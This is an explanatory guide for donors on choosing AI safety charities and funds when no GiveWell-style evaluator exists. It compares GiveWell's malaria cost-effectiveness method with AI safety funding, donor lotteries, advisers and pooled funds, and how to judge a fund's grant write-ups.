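# Choosing where to donate for AI safety without a rigorous charity evaluator

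## Why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell

AI safety charities are nonprofits that try to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research on AI systems, some work on laws and policy, and some train people to enter the field. It is hard for a donor to judge from outside which group would do the most good with the money. In global health, donors can leave much of this work to a charity evaluator, which researches charities and publishes recommendations with its reasons. The best known is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007.

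Nobody does GiveWell's job for AI safety. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had published estimates of what a donation to a given AI safety group achieves, such as how far $10 million would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 2035. Michael Dickens, a forum member who makes rough estimates of this sort, replied that no such evaluator exists. Several people who work in the field or fund it offered explanations, some stronger than others.

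### How GiveWell judges a charity

Malaria Consortium's seasonal malaria chemoprevention programme, one of GiveWell's Top Charities, gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. Trained distributors go door to door, give the first day's doses themselves and leave the rest with the child's caregiver. GiveWell (2026) confirmed in May that the programme is still a Top Charity, and reported directing more than $500 million to seasonal malaria chemoprevention.

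GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) starts from a review of seven randomized controlled trials with 12,589 participants, in which the medicine cut malaria cases by 74%. It drops one trial that gave the medicine every eight weeks instead of every month and adds a newer one, which raises the figure to 75%. It then multiplies this by 0.95, because published studies tend to overstate a treatment's effect, and divides by 0.9, because only about 90% of the children in the trials received the medicine. The result is a 79% reduction for a child who does receive it.

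GiveWell next turns this into a cost-effectiveness estimate, a calculation of how much good a given sum does. For $1 million spent in Burkina Faso, the main steps are these:

| Step | GiveWell's figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of protecting one child for a year | $5.69 |
| Children protected | about 176,000 |
| Yearly risk that an unprotected child dies of malaria or its indirect effects | 0.67% |
| Share of those deaths that fall in the malaria season | 70% |
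| Reduction in deaths among children who receive the medicine | 79% |

Multiplying the number of children by the three percentages gives about 650 deaths averted, or roughly $1,500 per death averted. To compare this with programmes that do other kinds of good, GiveWell assigns 1 unit of value to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 116 units to averting the death of a child under five. On that scale, the children's lives alone make the programme 23 times as good as giving out the same money in cash. GiveWell then adds the benefits for older people and for children's later incomes, and makes smaller corrections for factors such as drug resistance.

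The largest correction is for what other funders would have done. If someone else would have paid for the same campaign, GiveWell's money changed very little. A donation's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. GiveWell does work alongside other funders. *Malaria Consortium*, a GiveWell page on one of its grants, records that GiveWell paid for five of the nine districts in Uganda's Karamoja region in 2023 and expected the Global Fund, a large international health funder, to cover the other four. In Burkina Faso, GiveWell cuts its estimate by 43% to allow for money that others would have spent, which leaves a final figure of 18 times cash. Across all the places where it supports the programme, its estimates range from about $2,000 to $7,000 per death averted.

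A charity can do excellent work and still have no good use for more money. GiveWell therefore also looks at room for more funding, which is the additional money a group could use well and would not otherwise receive. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2021) gives a figure of $109.6 million for 2022 to 2024. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight*, a later fundraising appeal, gives a figure of $100 million to $200 million a year.

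GiveWell publishes its doubts along with its conclusions. It reports that one large study of real campaigns found a fall in malaria cases of only about 25% to 55%, far less than in the trials, and says it does not know why. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2024) puts coverage at 78% to 92% of the intended children, depending on the country, but warns that the surveys rely on caregivers' reports and that most had no audit. Outsiders can use these details to challenge GiveWell. The essay *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication* reviews the same trials and asks GiveWell to pay for a new one.

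Even GiveWell meets this standard for only part of its work. In 2025, by its own count, $303 million, or 71% of the money it directed, went to programmes outside the Top Charities. In late 2026, GiveWell asked donors to give to its All Grants Fund, which also pays for pilot programmes and research (*Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*). This is a pooled fund, which combines money from many donors and has grantmakers decide which projects receive it. Donors to the fund therefore rely on GiveWell's judgment as well as its calculations.

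### Who pays for AI safety work

A few large funders supply most of the money for AI safety. Estimates from 2026, based on public grant lists, funders' announcements and some guesswork, put Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) far ahead. It mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, moved about $35 million. The channels that small donors have used move much less. Manifund, a platform where people fund projects publicly, moved about $6 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that announced during 2026 that it would close, looked likely to give about $3 million that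 year. Funders sometimes give through one another, so such figures count some money twice, but Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total was roughly three-quarters.

More people will soon need advice on where to donate. The AI company Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*), and many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their stock. The company matches their gifts of shares, but many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

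### No final outcome to count

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a charity prevented. In his reply to Trazzi, Dickens argued that no one could estimate a reduction in extinction risk with anything near GiveWell's rigor. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, noted that it takes a long time to learn whether work in this field succeeded. Even projects with visible results are hard to evaluate. *Mo Putera's Quick takes* quotes a review of ACX Grants, a programme that had spent about $3 million on small grants over two rounds. The reviewer counts a new AI safety law as an intermediate result, because the law succeeds only if it prevents a disaster.

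This obstacle is real but smaller than it sounds, because GiveWell also infers the outcome it cares about from an intermediate measure. It has no direct count of the deaths its money averts. The trials in the review were too small to show a clear effect on deaths. The estimate was a fall of about a third, with a margin of error wide enough to include a rise. A later trial in Senegal, which Cissé and colleagues published in 2016, covered about 160,000 children by its third year and still detected no effect on deaths from all causes, partly because fewer children died than the researchers had expected. The trials did measure cases of malaria. GiveWell assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion as cases, and supports the assumption with two trials in which severe malaria fell by 73%, about as much as malaria in general.

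An AI safety evaluator could measure intermediate steps too, such as how many graduates of a training programme still work in the field two years later, or whether legislators adopted a group's draft text. But no one knows how much a trained researcher or an amended bill lowers the risk, because the AI catastrophe that these charities hope to prevent has never happened. GiveWell can say what a prevented case of malaria is worth because children die of the disease every year in known places at roughly known rates.

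Intermediate measures can help donors compare groups that have a similar theory of change, the chain of steps by which a group expects its work to reduce risk. For example, a donor choosing between two training programmes can reasonably prefer the one that spends less per graduate who stays in the field. That figure doesn't help a donor choose between a training programme and a group that lobbies Congress.

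### Assumptions that people dispute

Dickens argued in Trazzi's thread that if an evaluator guessed the missing conversion rates, readers would disagree widely about the guesses, and changing them would transform the answer. Claire Zabel, who then worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, noted that comparing an AI safety group with a malaria charity also means taking positions on population ethics (how to value the existence of future people) and on how many beings the far future will contain.

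Zabel's point matters most to a donor who is still choosing between causes. A donor who has already chosen AI safety needs to compare AI safety groups with each other. If two groups both aim to prevent extinction, the value of the far future multiplies the benefit of both equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. It can matter when groups aim to prevent different harms, but the donor can still set aside much of the philosophy for now.

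Disagreement about facts remains, and it is larger in AI safety than in global health. GiveWell also relies on guesses. It assumes that malaria indirectly causes another 0.75 deaths for each death that records attribute to it, an assumption it calls highly uncertain, and its units of value are moral judgments that a donor may reject. But the guesses have limits. When GiveWell's staff vary the malaria death rate in Burkina Faso across the middle half of the range they find plausible, estimated cost-effectiveness ranges from 8 to 25 times that of cash transfers, a factor of about three. Suppose, for illustration, that an estimate for a policy group multiplies three quantities: the chance that the group changes a law, the chance that the law changes what AI companies do, and the amount by which that change lowers the risk. If reasonable people differ by a factor of ten on each, their answers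 can differ by a factor of a thousand, which may be too wide a range to distinguish an outstanding group from a mediocre one.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to answer the questions needed to make a numerical estimate for each of several groups working on the long-term future. He did not arrive at figures that could rank them. He wrote that this would require someone to resolve and quantify the remaining uncertainties for each group, then convert every group's effect into a common unit. Dickens knew of no other effort like Sempere's.

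### A field that changes quickly

Zabel's other argument is that estimates go out of date sooner in AI safety. Research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. She contrasted this with the evidence behind GiveWell's recommendations, citing the Senegal trial, which took eight years from start to publication, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed when she commented.

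Her example makes global health look a little slower than it is. GiveWell uses the Senegal trial mainly to estimate the benefit to people who do not take the medicine, and lives saved among older children and adults make up only 4% of the modeled benefits in Burkina Faso. GiveWell says in a podcast that the trials of the programme ran between 2006 and 2011. The World Health Organization recommended the treatment in 2012, six years after the trials began, but that is still a very long time in AI.

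An AI safety evaluator therefore could not wait for studies of that kind. Its evaluations could still be useful, since a donor who gives every December needs a judgment that holds for about a year. The harder problem is the amount of work. GiveWell can revise an old report on malaria when new data arrive, while an AI safety evaluator would have to redo much of its work every year, often on groups with hardly any history. Malaria Consortium, for example, dates from 2003 and has years of coverage surveys, whereas a policy group that opened last spring may have only a website and a founder with a good reputation. Chen compared the field to early-stage venture investing, where people bet on unproven teams, and contrasted it with public stock markets, where analysts have plenty of data.

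### Few readers and reluctant writers

The remaining reasons concern who would read or write evaluations. Zabel thought that AI safety probably has far fewer small and mid-sized donors who would respond to published estimates, which makes the estimates less valuable. Of all the reasons in the thread, this one has held up worst. The gap is large, since GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, but donors cannot respond to estimates that nobody publishes, so their present number is weak evidence of how many would. An evaluator also doesn't need a huge audience to be worth funding. If one cost $1 million a year (an invented figure) and served only the roughly $9 million a year that passes through Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, it would justify its cost by making that money do about a ninth more good. That is not a high bar if AI safety groups differ in value as much as most people in the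 field believe, and Anthropic's listing lowers it further.

Chen's social explanation has held up better. In reply to Trazzi, he wrote that AI safety is a tight-knit field where people share impressions by word of mouth. Few people have the skill to analyze grants well, and those who do need a thick skin to publish criticism of people they know. As a result, a group can have a poor reputation among insiders for years without outside donors finding any public trace of it.

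Still, fear of giving offence explains a lack of published criticism better than a lack of published recommendations. An evaluator could publish only its recommendations and the reasons for them, and say nothing about the groups it passed over. GiveWell's work on Malaria Consortium depends on the charity's willingness to share its costs and survey data, and an AI safety evaluator could likewise evaluate only groups that volunteer. But donors couldn't tell whether the evaluator disliked an unmentioned group or had never looked at it.

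The large funders have the staff and information to evaluate charities, but they mostly keep the results private. According to Chen, Open Philanthropy and Longview gain little from publishing, because they will get their money either way and a published analysis gives critics something to attack. (Chen runs a platform that competes with them for attention, though nobody in the thread disputed the point.) GiveWell has a stronger incentive to publish, because it has to persuade many donors who are free to give elsewhere. It lists the grants from its Top Charities Fund and has published its reasoning for each since 2017, with a short delay for the newest (GiveWell, 2021).

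At least one major AI safety funder makes rough cost-effectiveness estimates, but a donor with $2,000 does not get to see them. A Longview staff member wrote in the same thread that Longview uses such estimates for AI safety, and offered its advice to donors who give more than $100,000 a year. Coefficient Giving has described how it makes judgment calls about the success rates of policy grants when it compares its own grants with GiveWell's. In 2022 it calculated that its method made the same grants look 18% more cost-effective than GiveWell's method did. Longview's use of estimates is hard to reconcile with the view that they are too unreliable to be of any use, and it suggests that small donors lack guidance partly because funders don't publish the estimates they have.

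### What a rougher evaluator could offer

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed in Trazzi's thread that a straight copy of GiveWell would fail, and proposed something narrower. An evaluator would state a worldview, a set of assumptions about how AI will develop and what could make it safer, and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions were true. Donors who expect governments to decide the outcome would use different estimates from donors who put more hope in technical research. This would keep disagreements about the big picture from affecting every estimate at once. Donors would still have to decide which worldview to believe, and the estimates within each one would still involve plenty of guesswork, since two people who both think legislation is the best approach can disagree about whether a particular group has any influence on it.

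Dickens went further. He had just listed the faults of rough estimates, yet he thought people in the field underrate them and should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. He had modeled whether AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark concerned with AI and harm to animals, was a better way to improve the values of a future superintelligent AI than ordinary animal advocacy, and warned that the inputs were "extremely made-up". Within a few hours, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied in the thread that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Other things equal, that correction makes the benchmark look about ten times as cost-effective. Kaņepājs could make it because Dickens had published his assumption. But the cost was the easiest input to check. Nobody could similarly correct the assumed effect of a benchmark on the values of a superintelligent AI, and the answer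 depends just as heavily on that effect.

Rough public numbers are therefore useful to donors mostly because they show where a recommendation comes from. When an estimate is published with its inputs, a donor can find the assumption that the conclusion depends on and ask someone about it, rather than having to trust the person who made the recommendation.

Very little of this work exists. In September 2025, Chen wrote that Manifund would probably publish some very rudimentary results soon. When another forum member asked in April 2026 what had come of it, Chen pointed to a single analysis he had done with Marcus Abramovitch on the cost-effectiveness of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. He said Manifund had no similar work on the way, but he knew of others, such as the platform grantmaking.ai, that were looking for people to do it at scale.

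## Deciding how much effort to spend and whether to delegate

With no charity evaluator to rely on, a donor to AI safety must decide how much research to do personally and how much to leave to others. The five main options are to give to a pooled fund, follow a published list of recommendations, enter a donor lottery, ask an adviser, or investigate groups and pick one. The best choice depends largely on the size of the gift, because investigating a group takes about as long for a $2,000 gift as for a $200,000 one.

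### What an hour of research is worth

Suppose 20 hours of research would make a gift 20% more effective than giving the same money to a good fund. For a $2,000 gift, the research would do as much good as donating an extra $400, or $20 per hour. A donor who can earn $50 an hour after tax would do more good by working 20 more hours and donating the extra $1,000. For a $200,000 gift, the research would do as much good as donating an extra $40,000, or $2,000 per hour, which is more than almost anyone could earn by working instead.

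No donor knows the real percentage in advance. The gain might come from a small chance of finding a much better group. A donor who has a one-in-five chance of finding a group twice as good as the fund, and otherwise gives to the fund, also gains 20% on average. But this only works if the donor can recognize the better group. Someone who mistakes a persuasive founder for a capable one may do worse than the fund. Fund managers compare projects all the time, so a newcomer who does 20 hours of research may not beat them at all.

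Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka opened in 2026 for people giving large sums, lets funders either choose projects themselves or follow evaluators who have studied the applications. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, estimates that funding organizations directly takes about 50 hours and choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about 10, while a funder who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three.

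As another illustration, suppose a donor gives $50,000 and values an hour at $50. Ten hours cost $500, so choosing an evaluator carefully is worthwhile if it improves the gift by more than 1%. Fifty hours cost $2,500 and need a 5% improvement. Evaluators also receive a fee of 2% of the money they direct, which is $1,000 here. By delegating, the donor is in effect paying $1,000 to save about 40 hours, or $25 an hour. For someone with $2,000 to give, 50 hours of work would cost more than the gift.

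This calculation changes for a donor who already knows the field. A researcher who has worked with a group may learn as much in two hours as an outsider does in 20, and the same 20% improvement on a $2,000 gift would then be worth $200 an hour. People who give every year can also reuse some of what they learn, though in AI safety it goes out of date quickly.

### What each option asks of a donor

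Giving to a fund takes the least time. *Donation guide* (2025), which sorts AI safety donors by how much time they have, recommends a fund or a donor lottery to people donating up to $1,000 who have an hour or less. Few public funds set a meaningful minimum donation. But donors have to trust the managers' judgment, and they usually find out which projects got the money only afterwards, if at all.

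Donors may also have to trust the legal arrangements. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a pooled fund for AI safety, takes gifts through the donation site Every.org. According to the fund's page there, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, Every.org must pass the money on without restriction, whatever the donor has asked for. The page lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the legal recipient but Lightcone Infrastructure as the fund's host, so a donor should ask which of them now holds the money.

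A donor can read a published list of recommendations in a few hours and use it for a gift of any size. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has rated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, published long lists of nonprofits in 2024 and 2025, and wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he planned a third for 2026. A list saves the donor from having to find groups, but the donor still has to choose among them. The donor must also trust that the author's information is recent and that a recommended group still needs money after other readers have given to it.

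Advisers save a donor more work than a list does, but most of them concentrate on people who give at least $100,000 a year.

Donors who investigate groups themselves rely less on other people but still depend heavily on what each group says about itself. Habryka warns in his launch post that applicants have every reason to oversell their work, and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organization could use. A donor with $5,000 is also less likely than a large funder to get a busy director to answer questions.

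### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives a small donor a chance to do research at the scale of a large one. Donors pay into a common pot, and a random draw picks one donor to direct all of it, with each donor's chance proportional to their contribution. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving and ran these lotteries until January 2025, gave the example of a donor who pays in $5,000 for a 5% chance of directing $100,000.

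On average, this donor directs the same amount as before, since 5% of $100,000 is $5,000. But the lottery saves research time, because only the winner has to do any research. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 hours of research would make the winner's $100,000 donation 20% more effective, a gain worth $20,000. A donor with a 5% chance of winning would do an average of one hour of research for an average gain of $1,000. Without the lottery, they would have to do all 20 hours to gain $1,000 on a $5,000 gift.

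According to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, the organization kept the odds fixed by setting the size of the pot in advance and having a wealthy backer guarantee the full amount in return for any chances that donors had not taken up. For the final lottery, it reported that 21 donors had paid $108,577.65 towards a $200,000 pot, which gave them a combined 54% chance of winning and left the rest to the backer. An anonymous donor won. Giving What We Can drew the winning number from a public source of random numbers so that anyone could check the result.

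Anyone who enters a donor lottery must accept that another person will probably direct the money, perhaps to a different cause. An AI safety donor's $5,000 could pay for malaria nets, but the same donor might win and send other people's malaria money to AI safety, and the two possibilities balance out on average. It is harder to trust that the winner will research where to give. Giving What We Can advised people to enter only if they, or someone they trusted, would spend more time on the decision if they won. It offered winners help from its staff and published the grants the winners recommended.

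*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* argues that the lotteries are so counterintuitive that they mostly attract people who already give carefully and have less to gain, and that the pots have been small. It also argues that a pooled fund brings the same economies of scale and is easier to explain. These are good reasons for an organization not to run a lottery, but they matter less to a donor who understands the idea and would do the research after winning.

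There may be no lottery to enter this year. Giving What We Can announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it would stop running lotteries and focus on its giving pledge. It had run 16 since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. It had begun preliminary talks about a handover with EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but neither appears to have opened a lottery for December 2026.

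A group of friends could still organize a donor lottery. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano ran the first one themselves in early 2017, according to *Donor lotteries*. Entrants paid into Christiano's donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends grants. A private lottery today would need a similar legal arrangement, and everyone would have to trust whoever holds the money.

### Advice for larger donors

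Longview suggests grants to donors who give more than $100,000 a year, according to *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors giving >$100k/year*. It concentrates its fuller advice on people who give more than $1 million. The service is free, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*. Longview recommends projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, and groups that need particular kinds of donors, such as residents of a certain country. A donor working alone would struggle to find these gaps, because finding them requires knowing other funders' plans.

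Longview's free advice calls for some caution because Longview also runs private funds. Its post *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes access to these funds as its main offer to donors giving over $100,000. One of them, the Frontier AI Fund, raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview sends reports on its private funds to donors instead of publishing them. Anyone considering a gift of more than $100,000 can ask for the Frontier AI Fund's first report, and should read it before taking advice to give there.

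Coefficient Giving also offers free advice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the organization has no firm minimum but focuses on major donors. Outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendations over two years, but mostly to global health, so its record of advising outside donors on AI safety is much smaller than that total suggests.

### Options in December 2026

The table below lists each organization's most recently announced terms. Several terms changed during 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund announced their closure, so donors should confirm the current terms before giving.

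| Option | Minimum gift | Who decides | What donors can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | None | Full-time staff at EA Funds | Public grants database; quarterly reports planned, the first by the end of 2026 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | None stated | The fund's grantmakers | Description of the fund and its team; ask for recent grants |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (Founders Pledge) | None stated | Founders Pledge | Amounts and reasons for AI grants made in the first half of 2026 |
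| Manifund | None stated | The donor, or a regrantor the donor supports | Public proposals and grants |
| Lightcone Commons | No strict rule, but funders should have a good chance of giving $50,000 in a round | The donor, who may follow evaluators | Participating funders see all applications and almost all evaluations |
| Frontier AI Fund (Longview) | Aimed at gifts over $100,000 | Longview's grantmakers | Public totals; reports go to donors, and the first to large prospective donors |
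| Longview's grant recommendations | Over $100,000 a year | The donor, with Longview's advice | Private recommendations |
| Coefficient Giving's advice | No firm minimum; focuses on major donors | The donor, with Coefficient Giving's advice | Private recommendations |

The regrantors in the Manifund row are people who each have a budget and use their own judgment to decide which projects to fund. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* describes them as experts in AI safety. A donor who trusts one of them can delegate to that person instead of choosing a whole fund.

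The first four options are the easiest for small donors to use. The Transformative AI Fund has the clearest plans for reporting but almost no track record. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the organization expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027. Until then, Giving What We Can accepts donations for the fund without recommending it.

Founders Pledge, which also advises donors, has already published its reasons for five grants in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The grants total about $1.16 million, including $200,000 from members of its community. The largest, $500,000, went to a team at the research group FAR.AI that tests whether AI models will manipulate people. A donor can read these explanations in half an hour and judge whether they make sense. Founders Pledge's fund also covers other global risks, so it suits donors who don't need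 every dollar to go to AI.

Giving What We Can also runs the Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy suggests the Risks and Resilience Fund to former Emerging Challenges Fund donors, but says it has not evaluated the suggested fund in depth. German-speaking donors can check whether Effektiv Spenden, a donation platform, still accepts donations to its AI safety fund.

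Fees differ as well. Lightcone Commons charges funders 3% on top of their grants, plus the evaluators' 2%, though it lowers both for very large donors. On $50,000, the two fees total $2,500. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund promises on its website to grant out everything it receives, minus payment processing fees.

### The case for delegating

EA Funds argues that most individuals will achieve more by donating through a fund than on their own. An individual donor mostly hears about groups with wide networks and publicity staff, which are often the groups that least need another donation. A fund receives applications from people few donors have heard of. Its staff can compare thousands of applications, follow what happens to earlier grantees and talk to other funders. They can also spread the cost of background checks and paperwork over many grants.

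EA Funds is raising money for its own fund, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument about finding projects is still persuasive, because donors can improve their judgment with practice but cannot fund a project they have never heard of. Manifund weakens the argument a little because anyone can browse the proposals there, although somebody still has to work out which are good.

For work on global catastrophic risks, Giving What We Can also prefers pooled funds run by specialist grantmakers, because the field moves quickly and results are hard to measure. Those are reasons to look for a skilled grantmaker, but a donor still needs another way to judge which funds have one.

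### The case for deciding personally

EA Funds acknowledges that some well-informed, well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would. A donor who has watched a colleague run a good project on very little money knows things a grantmaker would need weeks to learn. That donor can skip most of the 20 hours and give directly.

There is also a case for having many people make funding decisions. In *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, one contributor asked people with unusual ideas that nobody else would fund to support those ideas themselves instead of entering a lottery, and thought the same applied to giving through EA Funds. If everyone gave their money to the same few grantmakers, an idea those grantmakers disliked would have no other source of funding.

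This concern was prominent in 2024, when more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) advised. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. By one estimate, groups doing that work could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded. That made it unusually valuable for other donors to look for gaps.

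The advice depended on how much a donor gave. People giving $250,000 a year or more could ask Open Philanthropy for recommendations. Manifund offered to help anyone giving over $50,000 a year sponsor a regrantor who shared their interests. Smaller donors could help new groups get started and then bring them to Open Philanthropy's attention. One reader reported selling $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than planned to have money ready to donate. Much of this advice is now out of date because more funders have entered the field and some funds that small donors used have closed. But a small donor can still help a project that is too new or too small for a large funder to notice.

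Professional grantmakers also face limits. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that many of the grants he was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the charity that hosted the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy advocacy, and he considered fewer of them over time. Individual donors have more freedom to fund such work, though they often can't claim a tax deduction for it.

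Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmaking is the best way to develop deep views about the field. His fund relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. EA Funds, however, is betting on full-time staff for the Transformative AI Fund, partly because its Animal Welfare Fund did well after a similar change. A donor who delegates should therefore find out what other work a fund's managers do.

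For most people giving a few thousand dollars, a fund is the better default, because independent research is unlikely to improve their choice enough to justify the hours it takes. The main exception is a donor who already knows of a promising project and has good reason to think others have overlooked it.

### Donors in the middle

Delegation is harder for people who give enough to justify some research but too little to get personal advice. *Is EA prepared for an influx of new, medium-sized donors?* (Young, 2025) describes an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who wants to give money away effectively, doesn't agree with Coefficient Giving's approach and hasn't done enough research to choose a charity. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

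Young found no clear ranking of charities and no public page of fair criticism of them. Nor was there a simple tool to help newcomers find a suitable fund or adviser. (The post's "medium-sized" donors are sometimes very rich: one example has $100 million.)

People who replied to Young disagreed about whether such tools would help. An employee of a donor advisory group thought a quiz would be too superficial, because large donors have to decide whether they trust a particular grantmaker as well as whether it shares their values. Another commenter recommended ranking AI safety groups before comparing them with charities in other fields. Someone else would have welcomed 15 competing rankings, so that donors could see how people with different worldviews judged the same groups. Young still thought the tools were worth trying.

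Donors near the top of this range have since gained another option. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund required at least $250,000 from anyone joining a round as a funder. Lightcone Commons now asks for a realistic prospect of giving $50,000.

A donor with $20,000 is still too small for Lightcone Commons or Longview's recommendations. If this donor values an hour at $50, ten hours of research cost 2.5% of the gift. That is enough time to compare the recent grants of two or three funds, ask their managers a few questions, and choose between those funds without assessing the whole field.

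## Judging a pooled fund

A donor to a pooled fund relies on the judgment of the people who choose its grants. Those people can change while the fund's name and website stay the same. Before giving, a donor should find out who decides, what they have funded, what reasons they publish, how old the latest report is, how much money is unspent, and what will happen if the team leaves.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a good case to practise on because donors can now review its whole history. It opened in 2017, when few other funders gave to AI safety, and announced its closure in August 2026. In between, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which averages a little over $40,000 each.

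### Who decides

A fund should name its grantmakers and describe their past work. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. He previously ran the AI grant programme at the Astralis Foundation and led a donor group called Meta Charity Funders. The new fund has made almost no grants of its own, so a donor could ask him which grants from those earlier jobs went well and which failed. At launch, EA Funds was still hiring a second full-time grantmaker, so early donors were relying mostly on Lundin.

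It also helps to know how a team makes decisions. In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus. A committee can catch one person's mistakes, but it can also turn down an unusual project that only one member understands. The managers then sent their recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, which had the final say and ran its own checks before paying. Caleb Parikh has described how he came to consider fewer legally awkward grants, which suggests that a host can influence a fund's choices without rejecting any grants.

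A fund's managers also change. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former chair names three people, Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan, who joined as permanent managers and left during the chair's time there. Someone who set up a monthly donation because of one manager could easily have ended up relying on the judgment of someone they didn't know.

### What they have funded

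A list of past grants is usually a better guide than a mission statement. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists $50,000 for Lucius Caviola to spend two years at Harvard studying the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority. The grant fitted the fund's remit, but it probably isn't what most AI safety donors have in mind. The fund began to concentrate on AI only later. The Transformative AI Fund has a narrower remit, although it may also pay for work on digital sentience (whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally). EA Funds expects such grants to be a small minority.

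The size of a fund's grants shows what sort of group it backs. EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund will mostly make grants of less than $150,000 to people starting something new. The Emerging Challenges Fund, the public fund that Longview Philanthropy is closing, generally supported larger organizations. Longview reports that 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025 and that it made six grants that year.

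EA Funds warns that most of the new fund's grants will achieve little or nothing, and that a few great successes will have to make up for the rest. That is a reasonable way to fund new projects, but it makes the managers hard to judge, because for the first few years a team with poor judgment may have similar results to one with bad luck.

Large totals can also mislead. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Nearly a third of all the fund's grants date from that second period, when its managers had more applications than they could easily handle. A donor who wants to judge a particular manager should ask for the grants made during that manager's time at the fund.

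### What a grant write-up can show

The Long-Term Future Fund used to explain its grants in public. One of the shorter explanations from April 2019 covers $40,000 for the researcher Shahar Avin, who wanted to expand his role-play exercises about AI strategy and help new researchers into the field. It is two sentences long. A donor who checked it against some obvious questions would find the following:

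| Question | Answer in the write-up |
|---|---|
| What will the money pay for? | A research assistant and other research expenses |
| Why this person? | The managers liked his past work, with one report given as an example, and several people they trusted recommended him |
| Who recommended him, and do they work with him? | None |
| Would the work have gone ahead without the grant? | None |
| What was the case against the grant? | None |
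| What would count as success? | Only the general aims of expanding the exercises and helping new researchers |

The report is the most useful item because a donor can read it and judge its quality. The recommendations are much less useful to an outsider, who can't tell whether they came from independent experts or from Avin's friends. A donor could also look up how the exercises turned out, but the write-up includes no target to compare the result with.

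A donor can start to see how a fund's managers think by reading 20 of its grant write-ups, though a single one shows little. The donor might notice that the managers often rely on personal recommendations or never mention a project's weaknesses. The best grants to start with are in a field the donor knows well, where a weak argument is easier to spot.

As the fund grew, it explained its grants less fully. Its public record of another $40,000 grant, from the third quarter of 2023, lists the purpose only as "Part-time salary for independent AI safety research". The fund still published fuller reasons for a small minority of grants, but it published almost no follow-up on results, so anyone who wants to grade its old grants has to find out what happened to them first.

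This is excusable, because explaining 263 grants would take more than 500 hours if each write-up took two hours (an invented figure), and most of the managers had other jobs. But a fund can explain a sample of its grants, as EA Funds plans to do for the Transformative AI Fund in quarterly reports that combine overall figures with representative write-ups. Managers who choose the sample themselves may be tempted to pick their favourites, so donors should ask how they chose it. A random sample would be more convincing, especially if it included one or two failed grants.

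### Old reports and unspent money

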